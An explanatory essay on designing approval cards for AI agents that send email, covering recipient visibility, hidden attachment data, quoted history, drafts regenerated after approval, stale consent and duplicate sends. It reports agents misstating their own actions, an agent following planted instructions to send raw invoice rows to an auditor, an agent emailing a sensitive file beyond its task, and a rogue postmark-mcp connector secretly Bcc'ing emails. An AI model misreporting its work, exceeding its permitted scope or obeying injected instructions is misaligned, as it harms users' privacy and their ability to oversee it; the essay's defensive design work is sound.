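A confirmation can list every recipient correctly but leave out whether they will see each other. In 2026 Xiao Ma reported that ChatGPT had put three competing lawyers in one thread, which would have been a mistake even if every address was correct.

A prompt such as "Email these three lawyers?" can mean two different actions. The agent can make three calls with one address each, or one call with three addresses in the `to` field. Separate calls don't reveal the lawyers to one another, while a single call shows each lawyer the other two and lets any of them reply to all. A single message with *n* visible recipients makes *n*(*n* − 1) such disclosures, or 6 for three lawyers and 1,560 for a message that lists 40 people individually.

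It is unclear whether Ma saw a confirmation. If a card listed three full addresses after "To", people who know email well could infer that all three recipients would get one shared message. It would have been safer for the card to read "1 email to 3 people, who will see each other's addresses." If the agent prepares separate emails, the card can show "3 separate emails" and let the user open each one. An agent can also make the reverse error. If it writes separately to three colleagues about finding a meeting time, they can't see each other's answers, although this is easier to fix.

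Bcc would have hidden the lawyers from one another, but all three would have received the same text, which rules out greeting each by name or asking each a different question. Bcc also depends on someone remembering to use it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has a separate category for personal data disclosed because an organisation did not use Bcc. According to a 2023 ICO news release, published with guidance on bulk email, organisations had reported nearly a thousand such failures since 2019, the most in education and the second most in health. The list of recipients can be more sensitive than anything in the message. The release mentions a reprimand to NHS Highland, a Scottish health authority, over one such breach, which affected people likely to be using HIV services.

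### How often people misdirect email

People made all of these mistakes long before agents did. Organisations in Guernsey reported 61 personal data breaches in the last quarter of 2025, and emails sent to the wrong recipient were the most common type, according to *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025* from the ODPA, the island's data protection authority. They were still the most common type in the following quarter, according to the ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*.

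Beyond Encryption, which sells email security, counted 539 cases of data emailed to the wrong recipient in the first quarter of 2024, using data from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). This was the most common type of incident. The ICO cautions that it assigns each incident to the category that fits best and that the way it records incidents changes over time.

These numbers are only a rough baseline. They count reported breaches of personal data, so they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed or reported, and messages like Ana's, which would embarrass a company without exposing anyone's personal details. They also don't include how many emails people sent correctly, so we can't use them to tell whether an agent picks the wrong recipient more or less often than a person does. They do show that misdirected email is common enough that a design that doesn't prevent it will fail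 regularly.

Researchers and mail companies have worked for some time on warnings about unintended recipients. In *Preventing Information Leaks in Email* (2007), Carvalho and Cohen treated such a recipient as an outlier among the people a message was addressed to. They took real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, added a simulated wrong recipient to each, and trained a program to find it from the text and from who usually wrote to whom. The program found the wrong recipient in almost 82% of test cases, though simulated mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. In 2009 Gmail introduced an experimental feature called "Got the wrong Bob?", which compared a message's recipients with the groups that the user normally emailed together and suggested a replacement for anyone who seemed out of place. Microsoft's mail system has long had MailTips, which can warn a sender that a group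 is large or includes people outside the organisation.

Most of these warnings appear in the window where a person writes an email. An agent that sends through a mail service's programming interface never opens that window. The mail system may have a record that the budget list has 40 members and two outsiders, and would have shown Ana this if she had typed the address herself. When an agent writes the message, the confirmation has to include these warnings.

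### What a confirmation should show

For the reply to the budget list, a confirmation that did so might look like this:

```
1 email, shared by everyone below

To:   Budget team <budget-team@example.com>
      40 people, including Tom Reed
      2 outside your company:
        Jo Ortiz  <jo@supplier.example>
        Kim Lund  <kim@consultant.example>
Cc:   nobody
Bcc:  nobody

You asked to send this to: Tom
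```

Program code can produce every line from the call, the company directory and Ana's request. It prints the address with each name and shows all three fields, writing "nobody" in any empty field so that Ana can tell it from a hidden one. It expands groups and counts their members. The top line covers the lawyers' case. The last line borrows an idea from Irshad and colleagues, who want a confirmation to mark any value that the user never mentioned. Ana never mentioned 39 of the 40 recipients.

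For a chat message, the equivalent details are the service, the company or workspace, the channel and the number of people who can read it. If two destinations have similar names, it is better for the agent to ask which one the user means before it prepares anything. Mac could have answered "the company's exec team or your personal one?" in a second, but spotting the wrong one on a finished card would have taken much more attention.

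Marking outsiders is hard because the software needs to know which group they are outside. The simplest test compares domains. It treats a contractor with a company address as an insider, and a colleague at a subsidiary with a different domain as an outsider. An administrator can correct the second error with a list of the company's domains, but correcting the first requires a directory that records who is a contractor. In Mac's case, everyone in the channel presumably belonged to his company, so neither a domain test nor a rule like "Ask first before sending any external email", which xAI gives as an example, would have flagged anyone. But the report was about his household finances, so all of his colleagues were outsiders. Software can't reliably work that out from addresses, although it could use his instruction to the agent to report only to him.

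All this takes up scarce space on a phone, but the long version is necessary only when the audience is large, unfamiliar or partly external. For the email Ana wanted, the recipient part of the card could be a single line, "To Tom Reed <tom@example.com> and nobody else", provided the software had checked that the Cc and Bcc fields were empty and that Tom's address was not a list.

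## Attachments, links and the surrounding conversation

Suppose Ana's confirmation correctly shows that only Tom will get her email. It lists the attachment under his address as "March_budget_final.xlsx". Tom will receive whatever that file contains, but Ana can see only the name somebody typed when they saved it.

### What a file name leaves out

Ana's folder might hold `March_budget_final.xlsx`, last edited on Tuesday, and `March_budget_v2.xlsx`, which Priya corrected on Thursday. An agent looking for the final version could reasonably choose Tuesday's file because of its name. Ana also wants the final version, so checking the filename would only make her more confident in the wrong file.

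Even the right file can contain data its sender hasn't seen. In 2022 an official at the UK's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet about applicants for relocation from Afghanistan. It supposedly covered a small number of people, but according to the ICO it contained hidden data on more than 18,000. The data was in a hidden tab, according to the BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak*, and the government expects the leak to eventually cost about £850 million. The case did not involve AI, and the ministry's guidance already mentioned removing hidden data. A confirmation that named the spreadsheet would not have helped, because the official presumably already knew its name.

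Office files can contain hidden data in many places. Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* lists hidden rows, columns and sheets in Excel, and comments and tracked changes in Word, which can include wording that somebody thought they had deleted. It also lists PivotTables, which matter especially for budgets. A PivotTable summarises many rows of Excel data in a small table but can keep a stored copy of the data behind it, so someone who emails a workbook showing only totals may be sending every row.

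Office's Document Inspector can find those stored copies but can't remove them, because the workbook might stop working. It also misses white text on a white background. Where it can remove hidden rows or sheets, doing so may change formula results elsewhere in the file. It seems better for an agent's software to report hidden content on the card than to remove it silently. After the Afghan breach, the ICO issued guidance on disclosing documents to the public. It suggests, among other things, converting files to simpler formats to reveal hidden data, according to Civil Service World's *ICO issues guidance on disclosing documents securely following MoD security breach*. Software could do the same before it shows Ana a preview.

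An agent may write an email that mentions an attachment but never add the file. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine office tasks and found mismatches of this general kind, between what agents claimed and what they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about failed delegation, found that agents misstated their own actions in 679 reports (10.3%). That figure covers every kind of task, so the rate for attachments could be quite different. If the card always has a line for attachments, even when it reads "none", Ana has a chance to notice that no file accompanies "here is the March budget".

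### A file the agent made itself

When the agent creates a file, it also chooses the name, and the user has probably never opened the file. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues describe, the user had allowed "summary totals only", but the agent asked to send the auditor a file of raw invoice rows called report.csv, a name that would also suit a file of totals. An attacker's planted instructions caused this, but an agent could create the same file without an attack if it thought the auditor would appreciate some detail.

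Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, meaning one that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the pending action to earlier steps. Their remedy is to keep a record of each file's lineage, the sources it came from. A trusted recorder logs what the agent actually reads and writes, without relying on the agent's own account. If the agent writes a file *z′* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the sources L of the new file include the sources of every input:

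L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

The rule is deliberately cautious. It keeps sensitive sources in the record, even though the agent may not have copied something from every input. The user can then read in the confirmation that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the logged events that support this.

A file of totals is also built from raw invoice rows, though, so knowing a file's source isn't enough to tell the file the user asked for from the one they ruled out. The monitor has to know whether the agent summed the rows or copied them, and Hossain and colleagues do have it check "summary totals only" against how the file was derived. For the reader of the card, "contains 2,000 invoice rows" would be clearer. Opening the file would show which kind it is, and its size would also be a clue. At about 100 characters per row, 2,000 invoices take up roughly 200 KB, while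 a dozen totals take up less than 1 KB.

Lineage is more useful when the contents are hard to recognise, for instance because the agent has compressed them or worked them into a long report. In tests on 80 cumulative violations, the monitor caught 69 with the lineage links and 48 without them. It caught only 51 when the recorder missed some of the agent's activity, which seems likely when an agent works through many outside services. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete, and a card could show that as "source unknown".

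Li and colleagues use permissions to control attachments. If a user chooses "Always Allow" for an ordinary email tool, the agent may send any file to anyone from then on. Their program, ConLeash, offers narrower permissions that specify both where a file comes from and who may receive it. It also marks sensitive data and keeps the mark when the agent compresses the file. A rule that Tom may receive files from the budget folder would stop the agent from sending him Ana's medical letters. It would not stop the agent from sending him Tuesday's budget instead of Thursday's, because both are in that folder.

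### A copy or a link

An attached copy stays as it was when the email was sent, but a link takes Tom to the document as it is when he opens it, including any edits made after Ana's approval. He can open it only if its permission settings allow him to.

Whether people send a link or an attachment may depend more on their office suite than on what they intend. According to Google, Gmail users can send a file from Google Drive either way, but files made in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides or Forms can go only as links. The new Outlook for Windows defaults to links for files on OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's cloud storage services. According to *Cannot attach as copy*, a November 2025 answer on Microsoft's support forum, users have to choose a copy each time because no setting changes the default.

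Links and copies can also look alike. Outlook shortens a link to the file name and adds an Excel or Word icon, according to Microsoft's *Inserting a link as an attachment has changed in Outlook Desktop*. If a confirmation did the same, Ana would see `March_budget_v2.xlsx` whether the agent was sending a link or a copy.

According to Microsoft, Outlook gives each new link the default permission chosen by the organisation's administrator. If the default at Ana's company lets every employee edit, Tom could forward her email to the four colleagues on the thread and any of them could change her figures. Gmail checks whether the recipients have access to the file and, if they don't, prompts the sender to change its sharing settings. If the sender chooses "Anyone with the link", which works without a Google account, people who are forwarded the email or join the conversation later have the same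 access as the original recipients.

Both suites check mainly for access that is too narrow. Outlook turns a link red if a recipient can't open it, and lets the sender widen access, attach a copy or send anyway. To find out whether access is too broad, the sender has to click the link and read a small box. Agents may well also guard more against narrow access, since people rarely complain that too many others can open a file. If Tom can't open the budget, though, he'll complain within minutes, and "Anyone with the link" is a quick way to prevent that.

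Changing who can open a file may also be a separate tool call from sending the email. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which presents a system for deciding when agents should act, ask or refuse, includes this example:

```
create_public_link(
  path:        "Shared/customer-handoff-public.md",
  name:        "customer-handoff-doc",
  permissions: 1,
  password:    "",
  expire_date: ""
)
```

The user in the example had already approved a public link to this exact file, so the system lets the call run. The most important part of the call is the two pairs of empty quotation marks, which mean that the link has no password and never expires. A user could easily miss them on a card.

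If the agent changes the sharing settings before asking Ana about the email, rejecting the email doesn't undo the change. When someone shares a Drive file with specific people, Google emails each of them unless the person sharing it unticks a box, so Tom could hear about the budget even if Ana rejected the agent's email. It would be safer to put both actions on one card and carry out neither until she approves.

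### Earlier messages that travel along

By default, Outlook places the original message below a reply or forward. Users can turn this off for replies but not for forwards, according to Microsoft's *Change how the original message appears in replies and forwards*. Microsoft's *Reply to or forward an email message* explains that Outlook leaves attachments out of replies but automatically includes them in forwards.

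Suppose Ana has sent Tom the budget and now asks her agent to get the two missing invoices from Jo Ortiz, the account manager at the supplier. The agent finds the invoices mentioned in her email to Tom and forwards that email with a short note. The programming interface for Microsoft's mail service needs very little information for this. The request described by Microsoft identifies the original message and gives a comment and a list of recipients, so Ana's might look like this:

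```
forward(
  message:      "AAMkADA1...",
  comment:      "Hi Jo, could you please resend the two
                 missing invoices? Thanks, Ana",
  toRecipients: ["jo@supplier.example"]
)
```

A card that printed all of this would show Ana a polite 12-word note to the right person. Jo would also receive the budget spreadsheet, the news that Ana's company is 6% over plan, and the earlier emails quoted underneath. In one of them, Priya wrote on Monday that Jo's firm was "hopeless with paperwork" and suggested looking for another supplier. If the earlier emails come to 600 words, Ana would have seen 12 of the 612 words Jo receives, or about 2%.

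A reply that adds someone new to the thread can expose the same remarks, but not the spreadsheet. Developers can't always remove the attachments that a forward includes. In *Can't delete attachment on a forward draft using Graph API* (Ignacio, 2026), a developer reports creating a forward through the same interface and failing to delete its attachments.

Some tools built for agents add the quoted history themselves. OpenWork Labs' *Create a Gmail draft or threaded reply draft without attachments* documents one whose instructions tell the model to leave quoted text out of the body because the server will append it. The server's response includes a `quotedHistoryIncluded` field, but it arrives after the draft has been created, so a confirmation built from the tool call's arguments could not have shown the history. This tool only makes drafts, which the user sends from Gmail. The complete text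 is available there, although Gmail tends to fold quoted text behind three dots.

### The wrong conversation, or an old one

A reply can end up in a different conversation from the one shown on the card. According to Google's *Managing Threads*, software that places a message in a Gmail thread must supply the thread's identifier, match the subject, and fill in two headers, "References" and "In-Reply-To", that point to earlier messages.

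If the header lines are missing, a message may appear in the right thread for the sender but not for the recipient. In *Gmail "Create Draft" node doesn't create a real reply*, a user of the automation tool n8n describes a draft that appeared in the right thread in the user's own account but reached the recipient as a new conversation. The user suspected the missing header lines, which is plausible because other people's mail programs can't use an identifier from the sender's mailbox. If this happened to Ana's message, "Thread: Spring planning" would be accurate only in her own mailbox, and Tom would have to look for the earlier discussion himself.

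A wrong identifier can do more damage. If the agent confused "Spring planning" with Ana's emails with HR, a tool that automatically appends history could send Tom her budget note with those emails quoted below it.

A message can also be in the right thread but out of date. Suppose the agent reads the thread at 9:40 and drafts the note about the missing invoices and the travel line. At 9:52 Tom writes, "Found both invoices. Total is now $49,900, and please leave travel alone." The agent is busy with another task and doesn't show Ana the card until 10:05. The card matches the call exactly, but if she approves it, Tom gets the wrong total and an offer to change the travel line he just asked her to leave alone.

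An agent may not learn that a new message has arrived. *Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in a simulated world that changes while they work, with an adjustable setting for which events trigger notifications. Apart from the results of its own tool calls, an agent learns of events only through these notifications, which may not include new messages. It can still find them by checking the inbox. An agent that notices a new message may also have to correct work it has already done. In one *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) task, new messages raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and change the approved supplier while the agent is filling in a purchasing form. The agent then has to work out which of its earlier entries are now wrong.

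People also reply to older messages by mistake, and classic Outlook warns them when the message they are answering isn't the latest. The new Outlook launched without this warning. In *how do I know whether I'm replying to latest email*, a forum thread started by Vajrapu (2024), one user wrote in March 2026 that the warning had saved them from replying to an older email more times than they could count. Microsoft planned to restore the warning by the end of August 2026, on by default, according to Windows Latest's *New Outlook for Windows with three features* (2026).

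An agent's software can make the same check just before it displays the card, by comparing the message Ana is answering with the newest one in the thread. This would catch Tom's email from 9:52, but not the same news sent on Slack.

### What the card could show, and the cost

Most of these problems need only a line on the card. The reading times below are rough estimates that assume four words per second.

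| What to show | Example | Space | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened preview | The first page, or the first ten rows | Up to half a phone screen | 5 to 30 seconds |
| Size and version | "84 KB, edited Tuesday. A newer budget file exists." | 1 or 2 lines | 2 seconds |
| Source of the file | "Made by the agent today from 2,000 invoice rows." | 1 or 2 lines | 2 seconds |
| Sharing change | "Link. Anyone at your company will be able to edit." | 1 or 2 lines | 3 seconds |
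| Quoted text | "Also sends 5 earlier emails (600 words) that Jo hasn't seen." | 2 lines | 3 seconds, or 2½ minutes to read it all |
| Latest message | "Tom wrote again at 9:52, after the agent drafted this." | 1 or 2 lines | 3 seconds |

The preview takes the most effort to provide and is the only item that shows what is in the file. It would reveal the raw invoice rows immediately. It is much less useful for a 40-page report, where the problem may be on page 31, and it won't show a hidden sheet unless the software looks for one. File size is easy to provide but reveals only large differences, since correcting one figure in a budget barely changes the size. The edit time is more useful for telling versions apart.

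The five short lines take about 12 seconds to read for one email and four minutes for twenty, but most emails don't need all five. The software could always list the files and earlier emails a message carries, even if there are none, and add the other lines only when it finds something unusual. If it couldn't run a check, the card should show that too, because otherwise Ana will assume the check found nothing unusual.

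For the forward to Jo, the card might look like this:

```
Forward to Jo Ortiz <jo@supplier.example> and nobody else
Jo is outside your company

Your note:   Hi Jo, could you please resend the two missing
             invoices? Thanks, Ana
Also sends:  5 earlier emails (600 words) that Jo hasn't seen
             1 mentions Jo: Priya Shah, Monday
File:        March_budget_v2.xlsx, attached copy, 84 KB
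             3 sheets, 1 hidden
```

The line about Priya's email comes from a plain text search for the recipient's name. The search would miss "that supplier is hopeless", but it takes very little computation and points Ana to the email she would most regret sending. To fill in the rest, the software has to fetch the original message, since the call contains only its identifier. Microsoft's interface also lets software create the forward as a draft and send it later, so the complete message can be inspected before Ana decides.

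If Ana saw this card, she would probably cancel the forward and have the agent write Jo a new email with the same 12-word note. The new email would have no spreadsheet or earlier discussion to check.

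## Changes between approval and sending

Suppose the card for Ana's budget email shows the whole note, every recipient and the right spreadsheet, and she clicks Allow. The software still has to restart the paused agent, run the tool call and pass the message to a mail service. If any of these steps goes wrong, Tom can receive something different from what Ana approved.

Sometimes the call itself changes. In other cases, it runs exactly as approved but has a different effect because something it refers to has changed. Released products have had problems of both kinds. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) draws on 17 advisories (public notices of security flaws) for three agent products, whose developers have since fixed the flaws. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the action that ran, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the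 approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed.

### A second draft after the click

An agent may wait seconds or days for an answer, so the software usually saves its progress and stops running. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. According to LangChain, the company that makes it, a node that pauses for approval restarts from its first line once the answer arrives. Consider a developer who puts the whole job in one step:

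```
step send_budget:
    draft  = model writes an email to Tom
    answer = ask Ana to approve the draft     <- pauses here
    if answer is yes:
        send the draft
```

On the first run, the model writes the note about the $48,200 budget and Ana approves it. The step then starts again from the top, so the model writes another draft. When the code reaches the question, the framework fills in the answer Ana has already given, and the email goes out. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the second draft might be this:

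> Hi Tom, here is the March budget. It comes to $48,200, about 6% over plan. I'll cut the travel line by Friday. Best, Ana

The missing invoices have disappeared and the offer has become a promise. Ana approved the first draft, but Tom receives the second.

*LangGraph HITL*, by a developer who writes as anton, demonstrates the problem with a betting agent that compares two footballers. The user approves a bet on Messi. When the step restarts, the agent fetches new figures, picks Ronaldo and records the choice as confirmed. The "live" figures are random numbers, but real ones could also change between fetches.

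The safe ordering finishes the writing before the pause:

```
step write:
    draft = model writes an email to Tom
    save the draft

step review:
    answer = ask Ana to approve the saved draft     <- pauses here

step send:
    if answer is yes:
        send the saved draft
```

Only the review step restarts, and it just displays the existing draft. Sending comes after the pause, so a restart can't send the email before Ana has answered.

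LangChain's *Functional API overview* describes another solution, in which the developer wraps the model's work in a "task". The framework saves a finished task's result and restores it when the agent resumes. This worked on anton's own computer, but after deployment to LangChain's server the tasks ran again, with no error message. Separate steps worked in both places. The post is undated, and LangChain may have fixed the problem since.

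Some developers find the extra steps tiresome. In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, one calls splitting each step in two "ceremony forced by the runtime". For an email, though, the small amount of extra work is worth it.

The same problem can occur in LlamaIndex's toolkit, which lets a step wait for an answer partway through. LlamaIndex warns that all the code before the wait runs again, and generally recommends separate steps instead. OpenAI's toolkit avoids the problem in its standard approval process. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records the pending call, returns a saved state and later resumes the same run from there. LangChain's ready-made approval component also pauses only after the model has produced the call. Developers who write their own pause are probably most at risk.

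### Misplaced answers and replaced arguments

Even when a draft stays the same during the pause, Ana's answer can be applied to the wrong email. Suppose she reviews two emails, approving the one to Tom and rejecting the one to Jo. If a single LangGraph step asks both questions, the framework matches answers to questions by their order. If Jo has replied during the pause, a step that sorts emails by latest reply could ask in a different order when it restarts. Ana's "yes" would then apply to the email to Jo.

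LangChain tells developers to keep the order fixed. A newer mode of its approval component pairs each answer with the identifier of one call, and LangChain plans to make that mode the default.

The same component lets developers write a rule for when to ask for approval. The rule runs again after Ana answers, and if it no longer requires approval, the tool runs regardless of her answer. For example, a rule might require approval only for emails to people who aren't in her contacts. If another program adds Jo to her contacts before Ana answers, the email goes to Jo even if Ana clicks Reject. LangChain therefore tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call.

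A user can also change the call deliberately, by editing the message during approval. In TanStack's toolkit for web applications, the edited arguments replace the model's entire set. If Ana corrects a typo and the form returns only the address, subject and body, the attachment disappears. The toolkit checks that the new arguments have a valid format, but an email without an attachment usually passes. It would be safer to show Ana the whole message again after any edit.

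LangChain also warns that large edits may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again. If Ana deletes the travel offer, the model might treat its email as incomplete and prepare a second one. By default, LangChain's component adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call, which should make a repeat less likely.

A toolkit can also refuse to run altered arguments. According to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, the toolkit processes the input again when the agent continues, checks that the result matches the approved input, and never substitutes a different value. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that the executed action could differ from the approved one in four of the eight agent frameworks they could measure.

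### One approval, two emails

Suppose the mail service accepts Ana's email, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent's software. The software can't distinguish this from a case where the email was never sent. If it resends the email, Tom may get two copies, and if it doesn't, he may get none.

Programmers call an operation idempotent when doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent because a second cancellation changes nothing, but sending an email twice delivers two copies. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites evidence that the most capable agents often repeat actions that aren't idempotent when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked.

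The surrounding software can also repeat a send. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can resume interrupted work, but ADK's *Resume stopped agents* says that this runs each tool at least once and possibly more often, and tells developers to prevent duplicates themselves where they would do harm. In LangGraph, a task that started but didn't finish may run again.

LangChain also documents a case in which the user triggers the repeat. If Ana answers several cards together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their cards still appear pending. She would naturally click them again, and the tools would run twice.

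If a retry sends something twice, a second copy of the budget is only a nuisance, but a second order to a supplier can cost money. If the agent rewrites the email before retrying, Tom may get two emails with different promises.

*LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a system for checking agents' tool calls, includes a safeguard against repeats. The software records a "dispatch reservation" before the tool runs, and a single-use action can't run again while its outcome is unknown. For Ana's email, the logic might look like this:

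```
if this approval already has a reservation:
    don't send; find out whether the email went out
else:
    reserve the approval
    send the email
    record the result
```

The software has to make the reservation before it sends the email. If it sent the email first and crashed before recording that it had, it would send another after a restart. But if it crashes between the reservation and the send, Tom gets no email until someone checks whether it was sent, for instance by looking in Ana's Sent folder.

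LangChain suggests idempotency keys for the same purpose. The software attaches a unique label to each request, and the receiving service ignores a second request with the same label. This helps only with mail services that support them.

### The same call with a different effect

All the failures so far involve a changed, misplaced or repeated call. Stale consent is harder to detect because the software runs the approved call once, with every argument intact. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper listed for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, names five causes. In Ana's case, they might look like this:

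| Cause | What the approved call contains | What changes before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Alias expansion | `budget-team@example.com` | A supplier joins the list |
| Repeated query | "Everyone who hasn't sent March figures" | The search runs again and finds different people |
| Default value | No sending account | Ana's default switches from her work account to her personal one |
| Changeable pointer | "Latest budget" as the attachment | Priya saves a new version |
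| State drift | "Reply to all" on a thread | A colleague adds a consultant to the thread |

The researchers compared ways of asking for approval using 1,377 valid tool calls that real language models proposed in four controlled settings where data could change. Approving a tool, a whole session or the exact arguments each let through broader effects than the user had agreed to in 7.8% of proposals. Approving the exact arguments did no better because it protects against changes to the arguments, and these hadn't changed.

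Tools that accept references to be looked up later created substantially more opportunities for consent to become stale than tools that require concrete values. For example, if a send tool accepts only individual addresses, the mail server has no list to expand after the user approves the message.

Looking everything up before asking for approval solves only part of the problem. The software would replace "Budget team" with 40 addresses, show Ana those addresses and send to exactly those people. Approving resolved arguments in this way worked well where it applied, but it applied to only 49.0% of cases. It also still let through unsafe effects involving changeable pointers and default values, presumably because the file stored at a path can change even when the path is fully specified, and because the software has nothing to look up when the model leaves out an argument.

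The paper's own system, EffectGuard, works in three steps:

1. It rehearses the action to find out what it would do, without doing it.
2. It asks the user to approve that resolved effect.
3. Immediately before execution, it works out the effect again and runs the action only if the new effect stays within the approved one.

For the recipients of an email, the last step amounts to

*R*(sent) ⊆ *R*(approved),

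which means that everyone about to receive the message was among the people Ana approved. If one of the 40 members has left the list, the email can go to the other 39. If a supplier has joined, the software stops.

EffectGuard let through no broadened effects and blocked no harmless cases. Snapshot locking, a stricter method that was also tested, prevented unsafe effects but blocked harmless cases where the effect had not become broader.

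Emails need a slightly different rule, because a smaller effect can also be wrong. If Tom is the person who left the list, the email goes to 39 people Ana didn't have in mind and misses the only one she did. Removing "though two supplier invoices are still missing" makes the email's claim stronger. The software should require the text to match the approved version exactly, and check that the people the user named are still among the recipients.

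### How often effects change in practice

The 7.8% figure doesn't show how often this happens in everyday use. The settings were controlled, and a real inbox may have far fewer changeable references or far fewer changes during the interval that matters. The length of that interval makes a great difference. Suppose the membership of Ana's budget list changes once every 30 days on average, at random times. The chance of at least one change within *t* days is then

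1 − e^(−*t*/30).

| Time between looking up the list and sending | Chance that the list has changed |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.0002% |
| 1 hour | 0.14% |
| 3 days | 9.5% |

The list can change any time after the software looks it up for the card, which may be long before Ana clicks. The risk is small if the user approves the card at once and sends immediately. But LangGraph can wait for an answer indefinitely, and LangChain advises developers to read outside information again after a long pause.

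Relying on the model to notice changes seems unwise. Santos-Grueiro tested five models with a prompt that stated the rule about authorization. When they received timely notice of a change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized effects, while the Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. Without notice, all five usually completed the task with an unauthorized effect, even when they could have discovered the change by looking.

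### Which changes should cancel an approval

The simplest policy would be to cancel an approval whenever anything changes. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the downside of this policy. They studied 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job or granting someone access, and introduced harmful and harmless changes just before each action took effect. For example, when a stored copy of some data is ready for release, an auditor's note and a failed quality check would each change the version number of its record, but only the failed check would make the release unsafe.

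| The software blocks the action if... | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| the record the agent read has changed | 80% |
| a stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% |

None of these rules let through an unsafe action in the trials that the stated conditions covered. The condition-based rule safely completed 74.4% of all trials, compared with 38.1% for the rule about the record and 29.0% for the rule about the whole system. But when the researchers added five dangers that the stated conditions didn't cover, the condition-based rule missed all of them.

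That weakness matters more for email than for infrastructure, because a developer can require in advance that a data release pass a quality check, but nobody would think to write a condition for Tom replying at 9:52 to ask that the travel line stay as it is.

Checking a record and then updating it in a separate operation leaves a gap in which the record can change. A change timed to fall in that gap caused unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. A database can avoid this by checking and writing in a single operation. The agent's software usually can't do that for an email to a list, because the mail server expands the list after the software sends the message. Checking immediately before sending makes the gap very short but doesn't remove it.

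Zheng and colleagues also found that the software has to store which version of a record it showed the agent. When they let the models supply the version number, unsafe actions got through in 4.9% of decisions. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it was shown in 43.7% of its proposals.

Checks can also block actions over changes that don't matter. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an early version of a system that required an authorization record's identifier to stay the same. If another program created an equivalent record with a new identifier, the system needlessly blocked the action. The researchers switched to comparing what the record meant, including who had authority and under which policy. *LEANGUARD* is stricter and ties each confirmation to the exact proposal and to a numbered revision of the information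 the authorization depends on. How many harmless changes this blocks must depend on how much information each revision covers.

For Ana's email, a workable policy might be:

| Change after approval | Response |
|---|---|
| Any difference in the text, subject or attached file | Ask again |
| A new recipient, or the loss of someone Ana named | Ask again |
| A new message in the thread | Show her the message and let her decide |
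| Someone she didn't name leaves a list | Send |
| The mail service gives the same draft a new identifier | Send |

Asking Ana again takes a few seconds if she is at her desk. But if she approved the email on Friday for delivery on Monday morning and is now on a plane, she may miss the deadline while the agent waits for her reply. An agent could ask in advance whether to hold the email or send it slightly out of date, since the better choice depends on the email.

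### What mail software adds

The mail system may still change the message after the agent has finished. A mail program or server may add Ana's signature, which can include a job title or a mobile number she wouldn't give to a supplier. Other programs add the signature only in the window where a person writes, so an email sent by an agent may arrive without one.

Companies often add a legal notice to outgoing mail. Most recipients ignore it, but a notice that the company's emails are not binding can cast doubt on Ana's offer to cut the travel line by Friday. If the server adds the notice in transit, it may not appear in her Sent folder.

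Links can also change. Some sending services replace each link with a tracking address that records who clicked, and the recipient's security software may replace it again with one that scans the page first. The link normally still leads to the same document, but Tom sees an unfamiliar address instead of the `files.example.com` shown in the confirmation, and Ana may not have wanted anyone to track whether he opened it.

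Scheduling a message can change its meaning, even if the words stay the same, because people read it later. If Ana approves "I'll send the rest tomorrow" on Friday and Tom receives it on Monday, she means Saturday but he reads it as Tuesday. Ana's list also has a 9.5% chance of changing during the three-day delay. The card should show the delivery time with its time zone, and the software should repeat its checks at that time.

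An agent's software could show the user most routine additions if it knew about them. A line such as "Your company adds a confidentiality notice" would be enough for an addition that is always the same. The software can't show an addition that somebody has deliberately hidden.

In September 2025, this happened to users of postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI assistants send email. It imitated a product of Postmark, an email delivery company that had nothing to do with the connector. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then altered version 1.0.16 to send a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the altered version to two days later. Koi, the security company that discovered the alteration, said the connector was installed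 about 1,500 times a week.

If Ana's agent had used this connector, her card could have shown "Bcc: nobody" and accurately described the call, because the connector added the extra recipient after receiving the call. Comparing the call with the approved version just before execution would also have found no difference. To catch the extra recipient, someone had to inspect the connector's code or what it passed to the mail service.

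### One approval for many later messages

A user who had chosen "Always Allow" for postmark-mcp before the alteration would have kept allowing it afterwards. Even with a connector that works as described, a standing permission covers messages not yet written. If Ana chooses "Always Allow" at the first of 80 emails that her agent sends in a month, she has allowed all 80 after seeing only one.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry, and the agent asks to email a brochure and search for prices. Tired of prompts, the user permanently approves the tools. The agent later searches the user's whole home directory, compresses a sensitive file and emails it. No prompt appears, because the approval covers every use of the tools.

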